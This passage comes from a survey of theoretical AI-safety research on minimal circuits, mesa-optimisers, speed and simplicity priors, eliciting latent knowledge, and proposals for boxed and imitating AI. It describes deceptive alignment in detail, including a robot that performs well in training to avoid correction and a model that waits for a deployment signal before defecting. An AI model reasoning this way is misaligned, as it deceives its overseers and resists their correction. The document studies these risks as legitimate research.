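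Another commenter considered the smallest circuit that takes a description of any Turing machine and prints the machine's successive states. If that machine simulates a human, the circuit simulates a consequentialist. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude problems that already contain agents.

Obfuscation also makes Christiano's conjecture harder to prove. Cryptographers can scramble a circuit so that it still computes the same function, but no efficient method can work out how. The natural proof would give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that solves the same problem. No efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is obfuscated. A smaller circuit may still exist, but the proof would have to show this without an efficient method for finding it. Christiano noted that this rules out most of the obvious strategies.

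He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Neural networks, for example, often use the same weights in many places. He hoped that answering the question would produce concepts useful for more important problems. Even without a proof, he would have welcomed a good explanation of why daemons are a concern, provided the explanation clearly didn't apply to the smallest circuit.

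### Upstream and downstream daemons

One commenter used human evolution to point out a gap in the intuition. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people mostly pursue things that used to lead to it, such as tasty food and friendship. The smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans do in some range of environments would probably also pursue food and friendship directly, because working out from first principles how each action affects reproduction takes more computation. Outside those environments, it would continue to pursue them even if they no longer helped it reproduce.

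Christiano accepted the point and separated two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance on the training data, as the desire for food leads to reproduction. A downstream daemon wants something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well in order to get it. The argument about skipping straight to "yes" applies only to downstream daemons. An upstream daemon has no such reasoning to remove, and its simple goal may be what keeps the circuit small.

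He considered upstream daemons much more likely but easier to deal with, because testing them in a wider range of situations can show where their goal leads them astray. A downstream daemon looks for the first opportunity to defect without being noticed, so wider testing may never reveal it. An upstream daemon can also become a downstream one. Another participant described one that notices what its selectors want, infers that they would remove it if they knew its real goal, and starts performing well to survive. Christiano thought people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve.

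Another comment supposed that the best circuit without a daemon is right 97% of the time and that a daemon could reach 99%. The daemon could then be right 98% of the time and use the other 1% for its own purposes. Someone replied that a downstream daemon would do better to stay at 99% until it had a chance to act decisively. Still, Christiano asked for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of accuracy, and any level below 100% leaves room for errors that aren't random.

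Another commenter offered a counterexample in which the training data come from an adversary. We play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit on the early ones to predict the opponent's moves. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so in the early games it imitates a different agent that searches for a strategy whose best response is especially vulnerable to a counterattack. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves contains the imitated agent. The circuit helps us win the early games but misleads us in the later ones, which we lose.

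The example assumes that no smaller circuit can predict the moves without repeating the opponent's search. Even if that is true, the adversary comes from the problem rather than from the preference for small circuits. Christiano's restriction to problems without built-in agents would exclude this example.

### Hubinger's reduction

In 2019, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger gave a more general counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. A deceptive model performs well in training for the sake of later aims, so it has to spend time checking whether training is over. Hubinger explains that a time penalty looks promising because a model that simply does the task saves that time. But he argues that this advantage disappears if the smallest circuit does its own learning. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) tried to exploit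 the same advantage in machine learning.

He describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step:

$$T = (X, A, p, P, r)$$

X is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p gives the probability of starting in each state, P gives the probability of moving to each new state after an action, and r gives the reward for an action in a state. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and V_T(π) is the expected total reward from following π on task T.

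The predicate C(π, x) is true if policy π behaves deceptively in state x, and false otherwise. A policy counts as deceptive on a task if C is true in even one state. This definition covers a model Hubinger mentions in a comment, which behaves perfectly in training and acts catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored.

Now take a finite set of tasks, 𝒯, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average expected reward over these tasks reaches some level B:

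$$\mathbf{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\big[V_T(\pi)\big] \ge B$$

Hubinger assumes that π_learn searches for a good policy for the task it is given and then runs that policy. He also assumes that on at least one task in the set, T_bad, the policy it runs is deceptive.

He then combines the whole set into a single task, T\*. Its states are all the states of all the original tasks, kept separate, and each state keeps its original actions and rewards. The process starts by picking one of the tasks at random with equal probability, and then picks a starting state by that task's own rule. After that it never crosses from one task to another. The expected reward of any policy on T\* is therefore

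$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\big[V_T(\pi)\big]$$

If a policy's expected rewards on three tasks are 9, 9 and 6, its expected reward on the combined task is 8. So a circuit reaches level B on T\* exactly when it reaches an average of B over the set. The smallest circuit that reaches B on T\* is therefore π_learn, the smallest that averages B over the set. Since π_learn is deceptive in some state of T_bad, and T\* includes that state, the smallest circuit for the single task T\* is deceptive.

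Hubinger supports his first assumption with the example of meta-learning, where one system has to solve many small learning problems. In each problem, the system might get some labelled images and have to label a new one. For a few such problems, the smallest circuit probably just stores the answers. But if each stored answer takes 10,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a billion gates however many problems there are, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 100,000 problems.

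He argues that the second assumption is plausible because the fastest search doesn't find the fastest model. Suppose a quick search takes a million steps and finds a model that runs for 1,000 steps, while a more thorough search takes five million and finds a model that runs for ten. If the circuit uses the model once, the quick search and its model together take fewer steps, 1,001,000 against 5,000,010. The penalty on the whole circuit therefore selects a slow inner model, which may have time for deception. With these numbers, the thorough search gives the lower total if the circuit uses the same model more than about 4,000 times, so the argument is strongest when the circuit uses each model only a few times.

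Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation might be part of the solution but can't be all of it. The outer circuit in his example does look for a policy that solves the task, but the penalty applies to the circuit as a whole and doesn't make its internal search prefer small circuits. He calls this a problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

### What the proof takes for granted

One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no properties of deception, so C could be any predicate. For example, C(π, x) could mean that the policy π chooses action seven in state x. The same steps would then show that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks ever chooses action seven, the smallest circuit for the combined task does too.

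The proof doesn't use the assumption about searching either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has a property on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. The reverse is trivial, because a single task is a set of one task. The commenter concluded that the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general than he had presented it, and said he had included the account of search to make it plausible that the assumptions hold for deception in particular.

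This reading of the argument seems right. Combining the tasks is a routine step, and the argument depends on whether the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks would contain a search that finds deceptive policies.

Another commenter doubted that it would contain a search at all. People use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, but a directly written one would be faster. Christiano's intuition was that selecting for efficiency removes unnecessary reasoning about motives. By the same logic, this selection should also remove the search and leave only its result. With several tasks, a series of yes-or-no tests could identify the current task and pick the right stored policy.

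Hubinger replied that a large table of stored policies takes many gates, even if lookups are fast. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped (convex) function. There are infinitely many of these functions, and he said he would be surprised if any method were much faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. His critic conceded that a table can't handle infinitely many inputs, but still expected good direct methods to beat general learning.

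Hubinger's example supports part of his case, since it is hard to see how a table could replace gradient descent there. But a search for the bottom of a bowl doesn't produce a policy with goals. His case requires tasks for which the most efficient method is to search among policies that might themselves be optimisers, and neither side showed whether such tasks exist. The search would also have to take far fewer steps than trying everything to make the circuit smaller, because for a problem with n input bits, a table needs roughly 2^n gates, and so does a search that takes 2^n steps.

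### Where the deception comes from

Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his original question, because the smallest circuit may learn internally and so produce a deceptive optimiser. He then asked, more narrowly, whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deception, or whether something else always causes it and the search is an "innocent bystander". In Hubinger's example the harm comes from the inner search, which no longer selects for small circuits. If selecting for small circuits is safe in itself, one could try to make the inner search select for them too.

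He sketched how this might work. Suppose that heavily penalising computation in one part of a model gives a search method that performs as well as others and never produces deception. People use this safe method to find a model M, which must make a long-range forecast that nobody can check directly. M runs an ordinary, unsafe search, finds a model X that does well on a small set of training examples, and reports X's forecast. Human evaluators can judge the forecast only by how M arrived at it.

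M could instead have used the safe method to find a different model, X\*, that does equally well on the same examples. Evaluators who understand why the safe method is better would trust X\* over X wherever the two disagree. They would give M a higher score for using X\*, so training would push M to use the safe method in its own searches.

This plan needs a safe method that performs as well as unsafe ones, and evaluators who can recognise when M has used it. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether anything like a speed prior could work this way at every level, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage people from trying.

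## Simplicity and speed as pressures on learned optimisers, 2019–2022

A program in a mixture can be an optimiser without simulating a universe in which one evolves, because its own code can contain a search procedure and an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and four colleagues, examines when training would select such a program, called a mesa-optimiser. The answer depends partly on whether training penalises a program's length or its running time. Over the next three years, researchers argued about whether these two penalties would favour deceptive optimisers over honest ones.

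All of this was theory. Hubinger and his colleagues called their work speculative, and thought that no machine-learning system of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimisers.

### Storing moves and searching for them

Two programs can play a game equally well even though only one of them is an optimiser. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 possible boards. One program stores a four-bit move for every board, so its table takes 78,732 bits, and it finds a move in perhaps ten steps. Another program plays out every possible continuation before it moves. For the opening move it goes through about 550,000 positions, or 5.5 million steps at ten steps each, but its code might be only 2,000 bits long. A third program follows fixed rules such as "complete a line if you can", which might take 3,000 bits and 200 steps. The code lengths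 and step counts are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus one bit per doubling of steps | Length plus one bit per 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 78,732 | 10 | 78,735 | 78,732 |
| Fixed rules | 3,000 | 200 | 3,008 | 3,004 |
| Search | 2,000 | 5,500,000 | 2,022 | 112,000 |

The search program ranks first if only length counts, and also under the Kt prior, where each doubling of running time counts as one bit. With a penalty of one bit per 50 steps, the rules rank first and even the lookup table ranks above the search program.

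*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that needs no mesa-optimiser, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. Even when a task doesn't need search, a strong preference for short programs could select a program that searches, as the paper's maze example shows. Suppose training uses one long maze with 1,000 forks. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, while a method for finding a path through any maze might take 500. Training that favours short programs could then produce one that solves every maze, even though it was trained on only one maze.

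Varied tasks also favour search, and the paper gives a toy model of why. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever it runs, and the rest to tune the program's behaviour directly. If there are N situations that each need a completely different policy, they have to share the tuning, so each situation gets

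$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Training favours the x that makes this total largest. Suppose it takes 100 bits of training to add one bit to the search. With ten situations, 100 bits of tuning would give each situation ten bits, so tuning is better. With 1,000 situations, tuning would give each one only a tenth of a bit, so search is better.

A time penalty has the opposite effect. If every step of search counts against a program, the program scores better when training has already found useful heuristics and stored them in it. Hubinger and his colleagues therefore expected a length penalty to favour mesa-optimisers and a time penalty to disfavour them. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. This conflicts with Hubinger's argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that such a circuit might do its own learning.

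### Which objective the optimiser has

The two penalties also affect the objective of any optimiser that training selects. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors behaves the same in these mazes as one whose objective is to reach red things, but the two would behave differently if the doors were blue.

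Many objectives fit the training data, but the designers intended only one of them. If training favours short descriptions, it will therefore probably find an unintended objective that is simpler than the intended one.

A time penalty also favours unintended objectives. An optimiser needs less computation to pursue such an objective directly, as humans pursue food and friendship, than to work out how each action serves the original goal. The paper calls the penalty a "double-edged sword" because it makes optimisers less likely to appear, but makes those that do appear more likely to pursue a convenient substitute for the training objective.

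An optimiser with the wrong objective may also deliberately perform well in training, and this is called deceptive alignment. The paper illustrates it with a robot that gets five attempts on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change that objective only during the first two attempts. If the robot goes to B straight away, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the last three attempts.

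The robot needs to have an objective that extends beyond the current attempt, understand something of what training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end.

Simplicity seems to favour deception because almost any long-term objective would give the robot the same reason to behave well in training. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe what the designers want and 20 bits to describe the simplest long-term objective. An honest optimiser that stores its objective needs the 1,000 bits, while a deceptive one needs only the 20 because it can infer from its observations what training rewards.

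However, an honest optimiser could save bits in the same way if its objective were to do whatever training rewards and it learned the details from observation. Hubinger and his colleagues call this corrigible alignment. They thought deception was more likely, because an optimiser must understand the training objective before its own objective can refer to it, and by then it may have started to deceive.

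In a forum discussion of whether *we will select for "explicit search processes with simple objectives"*, one participant objected that selection for short descriptions acts on the whole mesa-optimiser, not just its goal. A shorter goal is no advantage if it lengthens the rest of the program by as much as it saves. In the example with 20 and 1,000 bits, the deceptive optimiser is shorter only if it needs fewer than 980 extra bits to get from its goal to good behaviour in training.

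Pressure for speed seems to count against deception, because a deceptive optimiser takes time to reason about its training. But nobody knew how strong this effect was. If the task takes a billion steps and the reasoning adds only a thousand, the deceptive optimiser is slower by one part in a million.

It might not even need to check whether training is over. If the robot on the grid can't tell which attempt it is on, it does best to choose B at random with a probability somewhat above one half. It then reaches B about 1.13 times on average, slightly more than the one visit it gets by always choosing B.

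### Shavit's three programs

In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), Yonadav Shavit argues that combining the two penalties would usually select against deception. He distinguishes two ways a deceptive optimiser could arise. It might acquire a bad objective early in training and later protect it, which he calls path dependence. Or training might favour deceptive programs because they are simpler, even if it could reach any program. His argument addresses only the second case.

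Shavit sketches three programs in simplified Python. All of them contain the same search procedure and the same knowledge of the world outside training.

The fast honest program stores a proxy, an objective that closely matches what training rewards, and pursues it. The simple deceptive program stores the simplest possible objective, along with code for planning across training and the outside world. Every time it runs, it has to work out that it must get through training first, and then what training rewards. The fast deceptive program stores the proxy, the simplest objective and a test of whether it is still in training, such as checking whether anyone has factored RSA-2048.

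With invented numbers, and leaving out the code that all three share, the comparison looks like this.

| Program | What it stores | Bits | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Proxy (1,000) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Simple deceptive | Simplest objective (20), planning code (50) | 70 | 1,500,000 |
| Fast deceptive | Proxy (1,000), simplest objective (20), test (100) | 1,120 | 1,001,000 |

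The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any mixture of the two penalties. Shavit concludes that these penalties alone won't produce this kind of deception, though path dependence still could.

The simple deceptive program is 930 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 500,000 more steps, so which one the prior favours depends on how heavily it penalises time. At one bit per 100 steps, the extra time counts as 5,000 bits and the prior favours the honest program, but at one bit per 1,000 steps it counts as only 500 bits and the prior favours the deceptive one. Under the Kt prior, it counts as only about half a bit. Shavit's conclusion therefore holds only with a much steeper time penalty than the standard speed priors impose.

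Shavit thought that at most reasonable exchange rates between program length and computing time, storing a fact would be more efficient than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. He pointed to chess programs, where a few years of human improvements to the heuristics save an enormous amount of computing. The example shows how much time stored knowledge can save, but not how many bits of length a training procedure would trade for that time. He called his intuition vague and asked others to estimate the rate.

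### Adding computation until the task succeeds

Shavit also proposed a way to apply the penalty. Developers would first train the network with very little computation per action. If it performed badly, they would allow slightly more and train it again, repeating this until it performed well.

With the numbers in the table, if the limit rises by 600,000 steps at a time, the honest program can finish when the limit reaches 1,200,000, but the simple deceptive one can't. If the limit rises by 800,000 steps at a time, it jumps from 800,000 to 1,600,000. Both programs can then finish, and a preference for short programs selects the simple deceptive one. In either case, the fast deceptive program fits within the limit as soon as the honest one does, but it is longer than the honest one.

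Developers have their own reason to limit computation per episode, because using more leaves time for fewer episodes. With a budget of a million passes through the network, ten passes per episode allow 100,000 episodes, while eleven allow about 91,000.

Memory weakens the speed penalty on deceptive optimisers. If a network can carry information from one episode to the next, a deceptive optimiser can work out once what training rewards and then look it up in later episodes, so it needs very little extra time per episode. Shavit recommended avoiding this kind of memory where possible.

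All three of Shavit's programs contain a general search procedure that can take any objective. One commenter doubted that a trained network would contain such a procedure. Shavit agreed that real optimisers would look nothing like his sketches, but he thought his argument would be stronger if an objective were a large collection of heuristics, since storing two objectives would then take even more space.

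Another commenter proposed a program that Shavit had not listed. It stores a simple objective and a test for deployment, and works out what training rewards as it runs. On the invented numbers, it needs only about 120 bits. Shavit replied that an honest program can also work out what the environment rewards and then do it, without a separate objective or a test. This is the corrigible alignment of the 2019 paper. The commenter eventually agreed that the deceptive program would be slower or longer than an honest one built in the same way. But Shavit was assuming that "do what the environment rewards" has a short description inside the network, and as the commenter had pointed out, the lengths of descriptions depend on the language they are written in.

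Suppose people train an agent to keep a diamond safe, and they check on the diamond with cameras. The agent learns how they check and fools the cameras when it can. Shavit accepted that his argument doesn't apply to this case, because the agent has no secret second objective and is pursuing what training rewards.

### Hubinger's doubts about speed

Hubinger, who had discussed the argument with Shavit at length, was more sceptical of speed priors. A penalty on time alone selects lookup tables, so any useful speed prior must also penalise program length. Nobody knew which balance between the two would favour honest programs. Counting the gates in a circuit avoids having to choose a balance, because the count already reflects both length and time. Hubinger saw no particular reason to think the resulting balance was the right one, but he couldn't rule it out.

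He also expected fast programs to fail in new situations. Suppose the training data show 100 balls bouncing in a box, and each ball hits only its four nearest neighbours. A program that checks only those neighbours checks 200 pairs, while one that checks every pair checks 4,950. The faster program predicts the training data perfectly but fails once the balls start to mix. More varied training data would prevent this particular failure.

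*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* quotes another of his objections, which is based on double descent. As researchers enlarge a neural network, its performance on new data first improves, then worsens, then improves again. Performance is worst at about the size where the network can only just fit its training data. If a small network counts as a fast one, the fastest network that fits the data is about the size that performs worst. A commenter replied that these experiments usually vary a network's width, not its depth. A wider network does more work in parallel but needs no more sequential steps, so the objection counts against penalising total computation more than against penalising depth.

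Hubinger's objection about inner search, from *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, is harder to answer. He argues that the fastest search doesn't find the fastest program. A quick search takes the first adequate program it finds, and short programs are the easiest to find. The penalty on time could therefore make a program's inner search prefer simple programs, and a preference for simplicity seems to favour deception.

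One reply was that the steps of the inner program also count towards the total, so training would still put some pressure on it to be fast. Hubinger noted that a simplicity prior has a similar problem, because the simplest search procedure may not measure simplicity in the same way as the prior used to select it. He came to think that a shift towards speed would probably make systems safer but might make them less capable, and he doubted that it would be enough on its own.

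### The hope as a conjecture

In December 2022, a review of the debate, written under Hubinger's mentorship, stated the hope behind speed priors as a conjecture. According to the conjecture, for any set of tasks that don't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive.

"Fastest" could mean the fewest steps on average, the fewest steps on the hardest input, the fewest gates or the smallest circuit depth. The choice matters for deception. If the hardest input needs a million steps and an easy one needs a thousand, a limit based on the hardest input leaves 999,000 spare steps on the easy one, which a program could use to reason about training. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* therefore recommends penalising the average number of steps.

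Which program is fastest can also depend on the machine. Checking that a string of length n consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones takes about n log n steps on a one-tape Turing machine, but only about n steps on a two-tape machine.

Even with a fixed machine and measure, training probably couldn't find the fastest program. An efficient method for finding the smallest circuit for any problem would make it possible to break private-key cryptography, so a practical procedure would probably find only a fairly small one. That is a problem when the honest and deceptive programs have similar speeds. In the table of Shavit's programs, the fast deceptive one is only 0.1% slower than the honest one.

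The review treated inner search as the biggest obstacle to the conjecture and proved nothing that removes it.

### Translating or imitating

Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center found the same conflict between length and speed in their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which asks how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. In their example, a predictor forecasts what a security camera will record, and people train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

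A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own model of the world and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the recording would believe. In training, people ask only questions whose answers they are sure of, so both reporters give the same answers. But if a thief has stolen the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there.

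Suppose the simulator takes a million bits and a billion steps, because it has to run a whole human model of the world to answer each question. The translator takes two million bits, because it must map the predictor's unfamiliar concepts onto human ones, but only a million steps, because the predictor has already done most of the computation. With a penalty of one bit per 500 steps, the translator's total is about two million bits and the simulator's is three million, so the translator is favoured. With a penalty of one bit each time the number of steps doubles, the simulator is favoured by about a million bits.

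A larger predictor may change this. The simulator's length and running time depend mostly on the human it imitates, while the translator's may grow with the predictor. If the translator eventually needs 100 million bits and ten billion steps, the simulator is both shorter and faster, so no weighting of length against running time would favour the translator.

Christiano and his colleagues thought speed still gave the translator a meaningful advantage, though not enough to solve the problem alone. One reason is that neither reporter can reason perfectly in a limited time. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, so it may get more answers right with the same computation. Hubinger considered this fragile because it works only if the training questions are so hard that the simulator keeps making mistakes, and if the translator's extra bits improve accuracy more than any other use of those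 bits would.

People could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other, hoping that a dishonest reporter would need a lot of computation to keep them consistent. But the answers only need to be consistent as far as humans can tell, so the computation required may not grow with the predictor either.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar difficulty with rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the recording. Its answers then vary with the state without conveying the predictor's latent knowledge. If the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, this randomised version is too.

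*Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that deceptive alignment has the same structure. In both problems, an honest and a dishonest policy score equally well in training, so separating them requires some other penalty.

### Whether the optimiser or the target is at fault

*Risks from Learned Optimization* divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective of the mesa-optimiser that training produces. If an agent trained to find doors seeks red things instead, inner alignment has failed, because the training objective matched what the designers wanted.

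Hubinger disagreed with a commenter who suggested that a malign universal prior is also an inner failure. On the commenter's view, the designers wanted accurate predictions, which would have been harmless, but got a program that predicts accurately only while this serves its own ends.

Hubinger attributed a failure to the training objective, and called it outer, if a model with the best possible score on that objective would be bad. He argued that the best possible score on a prediction objective requires something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior. If this inference gives most of the weight to manipulative agents, a model could achieve the best score and still be malign, which would be an outer failure. On this view, an inner failure would mean that the model falls short of the best score. The commenter accepted the classification.

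Whether a malign prediction can be optimal depends on the target it is scored against. If the target is the true distribution of the data, a distorted prediction loses score whenever someone checks it, so agents who distort predictions fall short of the optimum. The malign prediction is optimal if the target is instead the best prediction available to someone who starts from the universal prior and has seen only the data so far. Hubinger's classification assumes this second target, which fits Solomonoff induction because a real predictor never has access to the true distribution.

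The classification affects which remedies could work. Better training can fix a model that falls short of its target. But if the universal prior is itself malign, a model that approximates it more closely will give the agents more influence, so the designers would have to change the prior or the way they use its predictions.

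## Proposals to make prediction safe by other means, 2016–2022

If the universal prior is malign, designers can change the prior or change how people use its predictions. Between 2016 and 2022, some researchers tried to remove the advantages that let agents outweigh honest programs. Others assumed that malign programs might have a large posterior weight anyway, and looked for ways to stop them from using it.

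### Giving the predictor the agents' advantage

Solomonoff induction can't make the anthropic update that agents in a simulated universe can make. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers a predictor that could make it by using naturalised induction, which models the predictor as a physical object in the world and infers where it might be.

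Taylor thinks aliens could exploit this too. They would guess what data people on Earth are likely to have, build many predictors that receive the same data, and follow that data with a manipulative message. If they build 999 such predictors for each one people build, a predictor that assigns equal probability to being any of the 1,000 will predict the aliens' message with 99.9% probability.

Even if the predictor discounts simulations as unreal, the aliens could use real planets instead. In Taylor's example, they turn spare galaxies into "zoos" full of planets like those where life evolves naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the person in the sealed room writes.

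She then considers weighting each predictor by how much its decisions affect the universe. If a natural Earth counts a million times as much as a zoo planet, the 999 zoo planets have only 0.1% of the weight. But the designers have to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens can exploit any mistake. They could give each zoo planet access to a worthless region of space that the designers mistakenly counted as important. If each zoo planet then counts 1,000 times as much, together they have about half the weight. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the measure of influence right.

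Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure of importance, because it would already care most about the decisions with the largest effects. But if the agent has to learn those goals by watching a person, aliens who control its predictions of that person can also distort the goals it learns.

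Taylor didn't expect a speed prior to solve the problem, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo, instead of simulating the universe around it. One commenter doubted this, because the program would seemingly still have to simulate the aliens to know which message they chose.

A much harsher penalty on computation might make prediction safe. Christiano thought that neural networks that never reuse a weight are probably benign. Like boolean circuits, they need new parts for every step of a computation, and training has to set the parameters of each part. Taylor suggested looking for a similar argument that covers networks with shared weights.

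### Penalising memory inside a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) penalise memory instead of time. They want to prevent an AI from seizing power in the outside world to control its own rewards.

Their AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, and the operator gives rewards. The AI tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the AI gets zero reward for all the remaining steps before the door opens. Power over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase the episode's rewards.

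However, the AI has to learn where its rewards come from, and two models may fit the data equally well. The reward is the number the operator types in one model, and the number stored in a certain memory cell, which someone could alter later, in the other. An AI that uses the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that tampers with the cell.

Cohen and colleagues therefore define the prior over models with a special kind of Turing machine. Between episodes it can use an unlimited work tape, but during an episode its only working memory is a short tape of ℓ cells. Each model's prior weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A model of the room alone can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

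Suppose the room-only model needs 1,000 cells and the other model needs 1,010, but the other model's program is 50 bits shorter. If β is 1/2, the ten extra cells reduce the other model's weight by a factor of 2^10, so it still outweighs the room-only model by a factor of 2^40. If β is 1/100, they reduce its weight by a factor of 10^20, and the room-only model outweighs the other by a factor of nearly 90,000.

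A model is benign, in the paper's sense, if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the AI's own actions in that episode cause. The main theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, the most probable model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

The proof first shows that the most probable model eventually becomes accurate. If the true model also starts with c times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory than it does, the chance that those models keep regaining the highest probability forever is at most 1/c. The designers can make c as large as they want by choosing a small enough β.

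The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the models, which makes the set of models so large that nobody could run the algorithm. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the memory assumption. Among above-median programs on a public leaderboard for game-playing agents, memory use grows with the size of the environment. This evidence is weak because it doesn't compare two models of the same room.

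The theorem also gives no limit on how many episodes pass before the benign model ranks first. Because memory use between episodes is not penalised, a civilisation could evolve on the unlimited tape and leave a short plan on the limited one. The theorem excludes such a program only if the plan takes more memory than the true model uses.

### Acting only where the leading programs agree

Cohen also worked on a method that leaves malign programs in the mixture but stops them from acting alone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that imitates a human demonstrator and, when its leading hypotheses disagree, asks the demonstrator what to do. Cohen doubted that simulated agents could aim their output, but studied the problem in case he was wrong.

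The imitator ranks its programs by posterior weight. It considers a program only if the program's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that program and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of these programs gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

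Suppose the imitator approves or refuses payments on a manager's behalf, α is 0.05, and only three programs exist. One of them is malign, and its goal is to get a particular payment approved.

| Program | Posterior weight | Chance it gives to "approve", routine payment | Chance it gives to "approve", critical payment | Weight after the manager refuses the critical payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 60% | 90% | 99% | 1.5% |
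| Honest and correct | 30% | 90% | 2% | 74.4% |
| Honest, slightly wrong | 10% | 80% | 5% | 24.1% |

All three programs have enough weight to count. For the routine payment, the lowest probabilities any of them gives are 80% for approving and 10% for refusing. The imitator acts with those probabilities and asks the manager the remaining 10% of the time. For the critical payment, the lowest probabilities are 2% and 1%, so it asks 97% of the time. If it used an ordinary weighted average instead, it would approve the critical payment with a probability of 60.5%. Using the lowest probabilities, the total probability of approval is about 3.9%, including cases where the manager approves the payment. If the manager refuses, the malign program's weight falls below the 5% threshold and the imitator stops using it.

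The method depends on α. If α were 0.4, the honest programs would have too little weight to be counted, and the imitator would follow the malign program and approve the critical payment with 99% probability.

Let w be the prior weight of the program that correctly describes the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the correct program always counts}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

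If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, this probability is at least 99%. They also limit the questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The imitator may ask infinitely many questions, but it must ask them less and less often. With two actions and the same w and α, the bound is about 4.8 × 10^19. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Halving both w and α makes it about 16 times as large.

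As long as the correct program is among those counted, nearly the same limit applies to the cubed differences between the imitator's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. If the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, the relative entropy between the imitator's and demonstrator's histories grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so its average per step goes to zero.

Another theorem limits the probability of any disaster that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. This limit shrinks only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of causing the disaster. With the figures above, even for a single step, the limit falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is less than about one in 10^1,600,000, so the guarantee is far too weak to rely on.

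In practice the imitator may need far fewer questions than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients, giving it 531,441 models of the agent to choose from. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 questions, while the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. No client quit in 20 runs. However, the test included no deceptive models.

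The proofs assume that the imitator's hypotheses include an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers also have to choose α without knowing w.

### How many questions malign programs can force

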